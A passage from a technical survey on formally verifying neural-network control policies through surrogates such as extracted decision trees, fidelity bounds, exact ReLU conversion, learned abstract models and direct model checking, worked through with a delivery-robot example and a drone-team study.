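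Auditors can also search for disagreements instead of relying on a sample to reveal them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calculates how far targeted sampling can reduce the number of labelled examples needed in a related problem, where an imperfect reward model stands in for the true objective. In its simplified setting, the reward model scores K kinds of bad output too highly. Together these outputs have a small probability ε, so the model's average error is small and it looks accurate. Correcting it takes on the order of (K/ε) · log K labelled examples with ordinary sampling, but on the order of K · log K with the paper's targeted sampling. If ε is 1%, that is a hundredfold difference. The calculation concerns rewards rather than policies, but rare disagreements between a tree and a network pose the same difficulty.

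For policies, the region method of Weiss and colleagues already works this way. *ORCAID* searches for weaknesses in the network itself. It takes a rule from the surrogate, mirrors it, for example from left to right, and overrides the network's decisions with the mirrored rule. If the reward rises, the search has found a situation the network handles badly. An auditor could adapt this to norms by counting violations instead of measuring reward. As with the region method, every disagreement the search finds is genuine, but finding none doesn't rule them out.

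## What a property proved of the surrogate says about the network

The proof that the delivery robot's tree meets the 5% limit doesn't cover the network. If the network stays in service, the operator needs a further argument that connects the tree's behavior to the network's.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Even if a model checker proves that no run of the surrogate breaks a rule, the network can still break it by taking an action that the surrogate would not take. A counterexample found in the surrogate may also not apply to the network, because it may depend on an action that the network would never take. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) identifies both problems as flaws of extracting an automaton first and checking it afterwards.

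If the surrogate can do everything the network can do, a proof that the surrogate never violates a rule also holds for the network, even if the surrogate can also do things the network can't. Khmelnitsky and colleagues study networks that accept or reject sequences, so in their setting the automaton must accept every sequence the network accepts. VIPER, Alergia and quantized bottlenecks don't establish this relation, and neither does fitting a surrogate to recorded behaviour in general. Exact conversion and bisimulation bounds can provide a link of this kind.

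A counterexample is easier to transfer to the network, because engineers can replay it. They feed the network the observations from the failing run, one step at a time, and compare its actions with the surrogate's. If the actions match at every step, the network also violates the rule on that run, at least within the environment model. When a rule limits a probability, engineers have to confirm more runs. One trip through the playground doesn't break a 5% limit, so they need enough confirmed runs for the total probability to exceed 5%.

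The Pong study shows that a failed replay proves little about the network. The network didn't lose when the tree's losing run was replayed on it but, as Bastani and colleagues note, it may have other losing runs. Its perfect score over 50 games doesn't rule this out, because the tree had the same score before Z3 found its fault. With 95% confidence, 50 games without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 6%.

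### A bound on the network's probability

Agreement between the network and the surrogate limits how much their probabilities of breaking the rule within H steps, p(network) and p(surrogate), can differ.

1. Start both policies in the same state, and use the same random numbers for the environment in both runs.
2. As long as the policies choose the same actions, they reach the same states. The two runs therefore coincide until the first disagreement.
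3. If the policies never disagree in H steps, the runs are identical, and either both break the rule or neither does.
4. The network can therefore break the rule where the surrogate doesn't only in an episode with at least one disagreement. Call the probability of such an episode D.
5. D is at most the sum, over all H steps, of the probability of a disagreement at that step. If ε is the average of these probabilities, the sum is H·ε.

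Together these steps give

p(network) ≤ p(surrogate) + D ≤ p(surrogate) + H·ε

The same argument works in the other direction, so p(network) is also at least p(surrogate) − H·ε.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use the same quantities to bound the reward that a copy loses relative to its expert. If an episode earns 1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of a violation, and their inequalities become the ones above. They note that the H·ε version is tight, since a gap of that order can arise in environments with only three states. An auditor who knows only the agreement therefore can't get a much better general bound.

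The bound depends on several assumptions, and published agreement figures often don't meet them.

- The auditor has to measure ε over complete episodes run by one of the two policies. Either policy will do, because the first disagreement happens in the same state on both runs. Foster and colleagues prove that D is the same either way. The value of ε can still differ. If the tree steers the robot onto the grass verge and then disagrees with the network at every step there, ε is much larger on the tree's runs than on the network's. An evenly spaced grid of states, or VIPER's reweighted training set, gives a figure that the bound can't use.
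- Both policies must face the same starting states and the same transition probabilities. If the environment model is wrong, p(surrogate) is wrong too, and no amount of agreement corrects it.
- If the policies have memory, the auditor has to compare them after the same history of observations.
- If the policies choose actions at random, ε is the average distance between their action distributions. Comparing one random draw from each policy would overstate it, since even a perfect copy would often draw a different action.
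- With several agents, the joint runs separate as soon as any one agent's surrogate disagrees with its network. If N agents each disagree at a rate of ε, the last term becomes N·H·ε.

Foster and colleagues also show that if a copy learns by maximising the probability of the expert's recorded actions, D shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded episodes, regardless of the horizon. The simplest version of their result assumes a deterministic expert and a class of models that contains the expert's exact policy. But a decision tree small enough to check usually can't represent the network exactly, so some disagreement remains no matter how many episodes the engineers record.

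### The robot's network breaks the rule

The robot's tree takes the short route when the battery is below 20%. Suppose the network's threshold is 25%, and the battery is below 25% on 6% of visits. The tree and the network then disagree only when the battery is between 20% and 25%, which happens on 2% of visits, so they agree on the other 98%. Extraction could miss this difference, because a record of 100 visits has a 13% chance of containing none with a battery level in that range, and CART then can't locate the network's threshold within that gap in the data.

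The tree enters the playground with probability 0.0448 and passes the 5% rule. For the network, the probability is

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.005 = 0.0647

The network breaks the rule even though the proof about the tree is correct and the tree matches 98% of the network's decisions. Each visit involves one choice of route, so H = 1 and the bound is 0.0448 + 0.02 = 0.0648, almost exactly the true value.

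The agreement figure would be the same if the network's threshold were lower than the tree's. A network that took the short route on 2% of visits would also agree with the tree 98% of the time, but would enter the playground on only 2.49% of visits. To certify the network through the tree, the operator would have to show that the two disagree on at most 0.52% of visits, the margin between 4.48% and 5%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 575 independent visits without a disagreement. The real network would almost certainly fail that test, because it disagrees with the tree about once in 50 visits.

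The bound treats every disagreement as if it turned a safe run into a violation. An exact calculation counts only the risk that each disagreement adds:

p(network) = p(surrogate) + E[Σ (x(s, net(s)) − x(s))]

Here x(s) is the probability that the surrogate breaks the rule from state s, and x(s,a) is the same probability if the robot takes action a once and then follows the surrogate. The sum is over the states the network visits in an episode, and E is the average over episodes. If H is fixed, the state must include the number of steps left. Terms where the policies agree are zero. For the robot, the disagreements add 0.02 × (1 − 0.005) = 0.0199, which gives 0.0647 again.

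This is the identity behind VIPER's theorem, with the tree and network swapped and violations replacing lost reward. Bastani and colleagues used theirs to analyse training, but an auditor could use this version to interpret disagreements. The model checker can compute x(s) and x(s,a) for the surrogate, and the auditor has to run the network only to find where it disagrees with the surrogate. Rare disagreements remain a problem, because one that leads to violations adds nothing to the estimate if it never occurs in the sample.

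### The bound for the drone teams

Farooq and Iqbal state the H·ε bound for their drones without proof and acknowledge that it is vacuous. Their episodes last up to 200 steps, and the trees disagree with the networks on 2.1% of held-out decisions, so H·ε is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. This is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. At this disagreement rate, the bound passes 1 at 48 steps.

The actual situation is worse because their formula omits the number of drones. They measured agreement for each drone separately, but a disagreement by any of the five can change the joint run, so the last term should be 5 × 200 × 0.021 = 21.

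Certifying the 1% collision limit from the verified 0.3% would require H·ε to be at most 0.7%, and so ε to be at most 0.000035. To show this with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 86,000 independent samples with no disagreements, each comparing all five drones in the same joint state. With separate samples for each drone, the permitted disagreement rate falls to 0.000007 and the number of samples rises to about 428,000. Farooq and Iqbal tested agreement on 20,000 pairs. Even with no disagreements on that test, the collision bound would have been about 3.3%, before any allowance for the number of drones.

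Consecutive steps of one episode are not independent samples, so the auditor would have to take one random step from each of 86,000 episodes. Estimating D directly takes far fewer episodes. If the trees and networks agreed throughout 427 complete episodes, D would be below 0.7% with 95% confidence. These drones would fail that test too, because a disagreement rate of 2.1% means an average of 4.2 disagreements per drone in a 200-step episode. Even if all the disagreements fell in as few episodes as possible, at least 2.1% of episodes would contain one. The bound using D would then be at least 2.4%, so the auditor cannot certify the 1% limit from these agreement figures alone.

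### What the drone simulations found

Because the bound was useless, Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks in simulation for 10,000 episodes and compared six results with those of the PRISM model built from the trees. The last column gives the margin they report for a 95% confidence interval, in percentage points.

| Event | PRISM model | Networks in simulation | Gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
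| two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| a drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| drones always keep their minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| the team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| the team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

Farooq and Iqbal write that the safety deviations are "all within 95% CIs", but every gap in the table is larger than its margin. The margins match what 10,000 independent episodes would give around the networks' figures, so the model's figures lie outside the intervals. Rounding could account for the mismatch on collisions and boundary crossings, but not on the minimum distance, where the gap is about twice the margin.

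The networks differ from the model, but they did better on all six measures. The three safety results in the table are well within their limits. If the 0.2% means 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes, the collision rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This figure pools five random seeds, so if each seed is a separate training run, one team's networks could be worse than the average. Like the model, the networks miss the 50% requirement for capturing all targets. The table has no simulation results for two of the five safety formulas, those on deadlock and constant contact, so there is no published evidence that the model's results on these two transfer to the networks.

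Part of the safety gap comes from the random mistakes that the researchers added to the trees in PRISM. Without these mistakes, the model's figures move to 0.25% for collisions, 1.9% for boundary crossings and 97.6% for minimum distance, which closes between half and two-thirds of each gap. Removing the mistakes changes the results for capturing all targets by less than 0.3 points, so that gap must come mainly from the trees' disagreements with the networks or from the simplified model of the other drones.

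Farooq and Iqbal attribute the difference between safety and capture to where the trees disagree with the networks. They found that 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas, where a drone has at least three others within communication range, and only 7% occurred when another drone was at a distance of 2 or less. This explanation is plausible, but the 7% doesn't show how often the trees are wrong at that distance. That also depends on the share of states in which drones are that close, which the paper doesn't give. If the share is 7%, the trees are no more accurate there than elsewhere, and if it is only 1%, they are wrong in about 15% of those states.

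The clustering doesn't make the bound useful either. If only disagreements close to another drone could cause a collision, they would make up 7% of 2.1%, or about 0.15% of decisions, and over 200 steps the bound would still allow an extra collision probability of 29%. That assumption is also too generous, because a different choice earlier in the run can bring two drones close together.

### Why not just simulate the network?

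One objection to the method is that engineers who can run the network 10,000 times in simulation can estimate its collision rate without extracting a tree, translating it into PRISM and accounting for how the tree differs from the network.

The objection is right for a single limit on a probability. Suppose the engineers want 95% confidence that the networks collide in fewer than 1% of episodes. Direct simulation needs 299 episodes without a collision, while the surrogate method needs 427 episodes without a disagreement, as well as the model checking. In general, direct simulation needs fewer episodes because its margin is the full limit, whereas the surrogate's own collision probability takes up part of that limit. Collisions are also rarer than disagreements for these drones, so direct simulation is much more likely to succeed. The evidence that the drones' networks meet the collision limit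 comes from the simulation, and the 52 minutes of model checking add nothing to it.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three ways of searching for mistakes in recurrent networks. They trained networks to imitate 30 random automata and wrote 138 specifications, each describing which sequences a network may accept. Each search was limited to ten minutes. One method tests the network on random sequences. Another extracts an automaton with L* and then checks it.

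The third method combines extraction with checking. Whenever L* proposes an automaton, a model checker compares it with the specification. If the checker finds a sequence that violates the specification, the program runs that sequence on the network. If the network violates the specification too, the search ends. Otherwise, L* uses the sequence to improve the automaton. If the automaton satisfies the specification, the program tests random sequences to see whether the network accepts any that the automaton rejects.

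| Method | Specifications with a mistake found | Average length of counterexample | Average queries to the network | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random testing | 122 | 111 | 286,063 | 92 s |
| extract, then check | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 | 444 s |
| combined | 109 | 11 | 28,318 | 21 s |

Random testing found the most mistakes, and the worst method by far was extracting a complete automaton before checking it. The combined method found almost as many mistakes as random testing with a tenth of the queries. Its counterexamples were also much shorter, which makes it easier to see what went wrong.

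Short counterexamples were especially useful on seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but for each one the combined method found a counterexample of length two, a pair of people whom the network wrongly linked. The sequences from random testing averaged 13 people, so somebody would still have had to find the faulty link in each.

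An automaton can also help researchers find a pattern of mistakes from a single one. In one case, the network wrongly accepted the sequence a, b, c, e, e, and the automaton contained a loop for the first four symbols. The researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting sequence. They found such patterns, which they call faulty flows, for 81 of the 109 counterexamples from the combined method.

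When neither finds a mistake, the combined method gives no stronger guarantee than random testing. Both let the researchers conclude with high confidence that the network makes few mistakes on random sequences. The proof about the automaton is exact, but the researchers use the same kind of sampling to estimate how closely the automaton matches the network. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution they sampled from, which may differ from the inputs the network receives in use.

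Checking the tree doesn't reduce the amount of simulation needed, even when violations are rare. If the operator allowed one violation in a million visits, direct simulation would need about 3 million visits without a violation. The model checker could compute the tree's violation probability exactly, however small, but showing that the network agrees with the tree closely enough would take at least as many visits. An auditor can still use the tree to decide where to look for violations, by replaying its most dangerous runs on the network and simulating the network from nearby states, where a violation is more likely than on an ordinary visit.

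The surrogate can also help explain a violation. Simulating the robot's network would show that the robot enters the playground on about 6.5% of visits. The tree would show that the battery level determines the route, which gives the operator something to fix, even though the tree's threshold is slightly wrong.

### Keeping proofs and measurements apart

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), a paper on language models, offers a clear way to report such results. It studies circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. One task it covers is deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark.

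According to Somani, when a circuit is too hard to encode for a solver, a proof can go through a surrogate only if the surrogate makes the same decision as the circuit, and the proposed explanation matches the surrogate, on every input in a stated finite domain. If either comparison covers only a sample, the result doesn't carry over to the circuit. In one test, a simple program matched all the examples used to fit or select it, but a solver found a three-symbol input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program chose a double quotation mark and both the circuit and its surrogate chose a single quotation mark.

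Larger samples reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. Somani used 256 prompts to select a circuit for matching brackets, which was right on all of them but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Another circuit, selected on 512 prompts, got one of 256 new prompts wrong.

For the main result, Somani modified a GPT-2-sized language model and proved properties of a circuit in the modified version. The paper separates what the solver verified, what the experiments only measured, and what the author does not claim. The drone study's results can be sorted the same way.

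| Status | Circuit of Somani | Drones of Farooq and Iqbal |
|---|---|---|
| proved | four properties of a circuit with three connections, on 1,280 fixed prompts | probabilities in the PRISM model built from the trees |
| measured | the modified model's general performance on text, and the effect of disabling parts of it | 97.9% agreement, and six results for the networks in simulation |
| not claimed | that the original model works this way, or that the circuit is right on other prompts | that the model's errors are all on the safe side, or that the results hold for other starting positions |

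Farooq and Iqbal make most of these distinctions in their discussion but are less careful in their abstract. There they describe the simulations as confirming that "verified safety properties transfer" to the networks, although the simulations covered only three of the five safety properties and measured the transfer but did not prove it. An operator who read only the abstract could conclude that someone had proved a limit on how often the networks let drones collide.

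## Constructions whose guarantee covers the deployed system

A proof about a policy covers a deployed delivery robot only if that policy picks the robot's route, or if a second proof connects it to the policy that does. Engineers can meet this condition by deploying the surrogate, converting the network into an exactly equivalent tree, training a new policy together with an environment model whose error they can bound, or checking the network itself without a surrogate.

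### Deploying the surrogate

If the operator installs the extracted tree in the robot instead of the network, the model checker's figure of 4.48% applies to the deployed policy, but the robot may perform somewhat worse. On the 2% of visits when the battery is between 20% and 25%, the tree takes the long way round where the network would have taken the shortcut, so those deliveries arrive later. The loss is small on many tasks, as with VIPER's trees in Pong and most of LEXPOP's three-node controllers, but it can be large on hard control tasks such as half-cheetah.

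The proof also depends on the environment model, which must describe the tree's inputs. The robot's tree takes input from a battery gauge, so the 4% in the model must be the share of visits on which the gauge shows less than 20%, whatever the actual charge.

To recover some of the lost performance, an operator could let the network take over in a few situations. The guarantee still holds if the model checker assumes the worst possible action whenever the network is in control. For the robot, the worst action is the shortcut. With the tree's margin of 0.52 percentage points, the network could override the tree's choice of the long route on about one visit in 190.

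### Converting the network into an equivalent tree

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) keeps the network deployed and verifies a decision tree that selects the same action for every input. This is possible for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind of artificial neuron. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

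The network divides the input space into regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, the same neurons have positive sums, so each action's score is a linear function of the input. The network selects the action with the highest score. Chang and colleagues build the tree from these regions.

1. Start at the root, with all possible inputs in one region.
2. Find the first neuron whose sum is positive for some inputs in the region and not for others, and split the region there. The earlier neurons are already settled, so the sum is a linear function of the input and the boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in any number of dimensions.
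3. Repeat until no neuron can split the region any further. If different actions can still have the highest score in different parts of it, split on which of two actions scores higher.
4. When only one action can win, turn the region into a leaf with that action.

The paper's example is a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and three actions. The neuron outputs one of the inputs, x, if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output. The tree first splits at x = 0. If x is zero or less, the first action has the highest score. If x is positive, the tree splits again at x = 0.001, with the first action below and the third above. The second action never has the highest score, so no leaf contains it.

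Steps 2 and 3 keep impossible branches out of the tree. Suppose one neuron in the robot's network has a positive sum only when the battery is above 30%. In a region where the battery is below 20%, the sum can't be positive, so splitting on that neuron would create a branch that no input reaches. The algorithm rules out such branches with linear programming, which quickly determines whether any input satisfies a list of linear inequalities. For a network with 64 hidden neurons, a tree that split on every neuron would have 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion.

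Even after pruning, the tree can be enormous. Chang and colleagues prove that the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to

2^A · ∏ (Nₗⁿ / n!)

where A is the number of actions, n is the number of inputs, Nₗ is the number of neurons in hidden layer l, and the product runs over the hidden layers. If n and the number of layers are fixed, this is polynomial in the width of the layers, whereas the worst case for some earlier conversions was exponential in the width. But every additional input raises the exponent. For two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the product is about 262,000 with two inputs, 1.9 billion with four and 700 trillion with eight. These are worst cases, and the researchers converted all their networks in under a minute, but those networks had only two or four inputs. A network that reads camera images has thousands.

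The tree is easier to verify because a formula for the network needs an extra variable for every neuron at every time step, while a formula for the tree only compares sums of the inputs. Chang and colleagues tested this on mountain car and cart-pole. They first encoded all the steps of an episode in one formula, as Bastani and colleagues did for Pong. On mountain car, even with the network that has one hidden neuron, the solver exceeded its limit of 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) on episodes longer than 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, it handled episodes of up to 64 steps. On cart-pole, it failed beyond ten steps for every controller.

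The researchers then computed the reachable states one or two steps at a time and enclosed each set in a rectangle. With this method, checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network on mountain car over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast on cart-pole over 25 steps. The speed-up tended to grow with the number of layers.

These results come from easy settings. The mountain car could start only within an interval 0.01 wide, and the cart-pole result covers only 25 steps, or half a second. Chang and colleagues also used their own solver for both the networks and the trees, and left a fuller comparison with leading network verifiers to future work. The speed-up is evidence that the tree is easier for that solver, but a specialised verifier might handle the original network just as quickly.

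The tree's equivalence to the network is a theorem, so anything proved about the tree also holds for the network, and there is no need to measure fidelity. If the robot's network is a small ReLU network that reads the battery level, the converted tree will contain the network's actual threshold of 25%. Model checking the tree gives 6.47%, so the operator learns that the network breaks the rule. But the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. A network on a real processor rounds its numbers, so it may select a different action from the tree when two actions have almost the same score.

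The same growth in the number of regions affects a closely related problem, listing every input for which a policy selects an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues report that exact methods don't scale to larger networks because they often divide the set of unsafe inputs into so many fragments that they run out of memory. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, a newer approximate method, took 12.8 seconds and found 90.8% of the unsafe inputs. That is useful for finding faults but not enough for a proof of safety, which must cover every input.

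The conversion also doesn't extend easily to transformers or recurrent networks. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use attention and softmax, which aren't linear within regions. One could in principle convert a recurrent ReLU network by treating its hidden state as extra inputs, but a hidden state of 64 numbers would add 64 to the input count n.

### Learning a model with a bound on its error

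Both of these constructions need an environment model that somebody has written. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, learn the model from experience instead, together with a simpler policy, and bound the difference between the model and the real environment. Their method has three main parts:

- an encoder, which converts each state of the real environment into a short code of zeros and ones
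- a discrete MDP whose states are these codes, with learned rewards and transition probabilities
- a distilled policy, which imitates the original network but receives only the code as input.

If the actions are continuous, a decoder converts the distilled policy's discrete actions into continuous ones. The encoder copies each state's labels into its code, so a state in the playground never has the same code as one outside it. Engineers therefore still need a reliable way to label real states.

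The theory is based on bisimulation, a strict form of equivalence. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. An observer who sees only labels and rewards cannot tell which of the two a run started in. Because learned models are never perfect, Delgrange and colleagues use a distance between states. It is zero for bisimilar states and otherwise equals the largest difference between them on any property in a broad family that includes reachability and safety.

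Two average errors determine how large this distance can be. L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the model's reward. L_P is the average distance between the real probabilities of the next code and the model's probabilities. Both averages are over the states that the distilled policy visits in the real environment. The bound is

average distance between a state and its code ≤ (L_R + γ·L_P) / (1 − γ)

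where γ is a discount factor below 1, which gives an event after t steps a weight of γᵗ. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, show that for a rule that mentions only labels, the reward term disappears:

average error in the discounted probability of an event ≤ γ·L_P / (1 − γ)

This resembles the H·ε bound, with model errors in place of disagreements between policies and 1/(1 − γ) in place of the horizon.

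With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an entry into the playground after 69 steps counts half as much as an immediate one. A 5% limit on the discounted probability is therefore weaker than the operator's rule, so engineers would have to set a lower limit.

### Which policy the bound covers

Delgrange and colleagues state that the bound covers the distilled policy, not the original network. The model checker can run the distilled policy inside the discrete model because that policy needs only the code, while the original network needs the full state, which the discrete model doesn't contain. During training, the researchers can run the network in the real environment and the model side by side, but they point out that this rules out conventional verification.

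An operator who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the distilled policy, including its encoder, which is a neural network. Delgrange and colleagues report that distilled policies recover the performance of the originals and sometimes exceed it. They attribute part of this to the encoder, which makes the distilled policy treat nearly equivalent states alike, while the original may not. However, distillation was laborious for policies very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

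The 2023 method improves on the 2021 one mainly in training. The earlier encoder could learn to ignore its input. In one cart-pole experiment, it used only two codes for all states unless the researchers changed how they sampled the training data. The newer method minimises the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. This puts the terms of the bound directly into the training objective. The newer method distilled policies up to ten times faster and generally produced better models.

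### Estimating the bound

Engineers estimate L_R by running the distilled policy in the real environment and averaging the differences between real and predicted rewards. L_P is harder to estimate because a continuous environment almost never returns to exactly the same state, so they can't observe the real transition probabilities from that state. Delgrange and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on L_P. At each step, they take the probability that the model assigned to the code that came next, subtract it from 1, and average the results.

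By their formula, estimating both terms to within ±0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 22,000 steps. But dividing by 1 − γ also multiplies the error, so when γ = 0.99, engineers need about 215 million steps to know the bound on a probability to within ±0.01. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so the actual number may be higher.

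A more basic problem is that the upper bound stays above zero even when the model is perfect, because the method counts ordinary randomness as model error. At the robot's junction, the battery is low with probability 0.04 and normal with probability 0.96. A model with exactly these probabilities has a true error of zero, but still gets an average of 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.077 for this step. The bound can stay above zero even in a deterministic environment, because two states with the same code may lead to states with different codes.

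The table applies the bound to the published results for five control tasks. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing up a two-jointed arm, and in Pendulum, it has to swing up a single rod and keep it upright. Depending on the task, failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle, or not reaching the goal before the episode ends. Delgrange and colleagues computed the failure probabilities with γ = 0.99, and the last column multiplies L_P by γ/(1 − γ) = 99.

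| Task | Codes in the model | Estimated upper bound on L_P | Discounted failure probability in the model | Bound on its average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cart-pole | 512 | 0.400 | 3.2% | 39.6 |
| mountain car | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0% | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.2% | 64.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 7.0% | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 3.5% | 53.4 |

An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound puts no limit on the error in any of these tasks. Guaranteeing an average error of at most one percentage point would require an L_P estimate of about 0.0001, less than a thousandth of the lowest one in the table.

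The models are probably much better than this. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the total discounted reward from the starting state in the model and in the real environment, and found differences of 0.04 to 4.3. If the rewards were scaled as the theory requires, these totals could lie anywhere between −50 and 50, so the differences are fairly small. But this is a measurement, like Farooq and Iqbal's drone simulations, and it concerns reward rather than failures.

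Even with a tighter estimate, the bound would still be an average over visited states. The robot may rarely visit states near a playground, so a large error there would hardly change the average. The researchers also prove a bound for any two individual states with the same code, but it is larger by a factor of 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s. If the robot spends 0.1% of its time in each of the two states, the factor is 2,000.

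The method needs only samples and labels, so it has a clear advantage when nobody can write down the environment's dynamics. So far it provides a model that engineers can check and a formula for its error, but no useful guarantee about the deployed policy on these tasks.

### Checking the network without a surrogate

COOL-MC, which found the 3.5% risk in the bridge-repair policy, queries the network at every state the policy can reach in a finite environment model and passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. Gross notes in the tool's 2022 paper that the network can have any architecture because the tool uses only its outputs.

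For the robot, the model might store the battery level in whole percentages. COOL-MC would query the network at every level that can occur at the junction, find that it takes the short route at 24% and the long route at 25%, and return 6.47%. Engineers wouldn't have to extract a tree or estimate how closely it matches the network.

The result is exact for the model if the model has finitely many states, each state determines the network's input, and the network has no memory. If the real gauge also shows fractions of a percent, the check doesn't cover the network's choice at 24.5%. Engineers may also train a network in one simulator and check it in a separate PRISM model. COOL-MC doesn't assume any formal relation between the two, so the engineers have to make sure the simulator and the model match.

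In one of Gross's tests, an agent has to cross a frozen lake and slips sideways on two moves out of three. After 100,000 training episodes, it still fell into the water with probability 0.18. The chain also helped to locate the danger, without the need for a readable surrogate. The agent always reached one particular cell safely, but slipping from there to a neighbouring cell reduced its chance of reaching the goal to 76%.

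Fixing the policy can also make a model small enough to check. In a collision-avoidance task on a 10-by-10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the complete MDP, which had 119 million transitions, but could check the chain for a trained network, which had 29 million. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the limit was only slightly higher.

| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions in the chain | Time to build | Time to check |
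|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 65 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 110 minutes | failed |

The number of states is the cube of the number of cells, because the agent and two obstacles can each be in any cell. A third obstacle on the smallest grid would give 100 million states, and at the same speed the tool would need about three and a half days just to build the chain. A bigger computer would raise the limit, but each additional object would still multiply the number of states on that grid by 100.

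Marzari and colleagues consider scalability the main bottleneck for every method that checks a policy over many steps. A search of a continuous environment cannot be complete unless engineers round or group the states. Recurrent networks cause a similar problem, because the search may keep finding new hidden states indefinitely.

COOL-MC can also give a guarantee when the network's exact input is uncertain. Engineers group similar values of an input, and the tool builds what Gross calls a permissive policy, which allows any action the network would select for at least one value in the group. The permissive policy can do everything the network can do, so its highest probability of a violation is an upper bound for the network.

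Suppose the robot's gauge is unreliable between 20% and 29%, and the battery is in this range on 5% of visits. The network takes the short route in part of the range and the long route in the rest, so the permissive policy allows either route throughout the range. Its probability of entering the playground is between 4.48%, if it always takes the long route in this range, and about 9.5%, if it always takes the short one. The network's actual probability, 6.47%, is inside that interval. Because the interval extends to both sides of the 5% limit, it neither certifies the network nor shows a violation.

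### Choosing between the four

When the environment model is small and finite and the network has no memory, checking the network directly is the best choice for an audit because it is exact. An extracted tree is then only needed to explain the result. For a small ReLU network in a continuous environment, the alternative is exact conversion. For larger networks, an operator who can change the policy should deploy a surrogate that passes the check.

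An auditor can't currently use any of the four constructions to assess a large recurrent network or a language-model agent as it stands. The operator could change the deployed system so that a guarantee can cover it, by adding a shield that blocks forbidden actions while the system runs. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated such shields mainly in small, discrete environments.

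Marzari and colleagues also list as an open question whether a guarantee should cover the policy alone, the policy in one environment, or the policy in a set of possible environments. If the set for the robot included winter, even the tree that passes today would fail.

| Construction | What runs | What engineers check | What they assume | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deploy the surrogate | the extracted tree or controller | the same tree or controller in an environment model | the environment model is right | lost performance, which can be large on hard tasks |
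| convert the network exactly | the original network | an equivalent tree with slanted splits | the environment model is right; the network uses ReLUs; rounding doesn't change its actions | a tree whose size can grow exponentially with the number of inputs |
| learn a model with a bounded error | the distilled policy and its encoder | the distilled policy in the learned model | the labels are right; the samples come from the environment in which the policy will act | possible loss of performance, millions of sampled steps, and published error bounds far above 1 |
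| check the network directly | the original network | the Markov chain that the network induces | the environment model is right and finite; the network has no memory | at least one query per reachable state; an 8 GB laptop failed at 3 million states |
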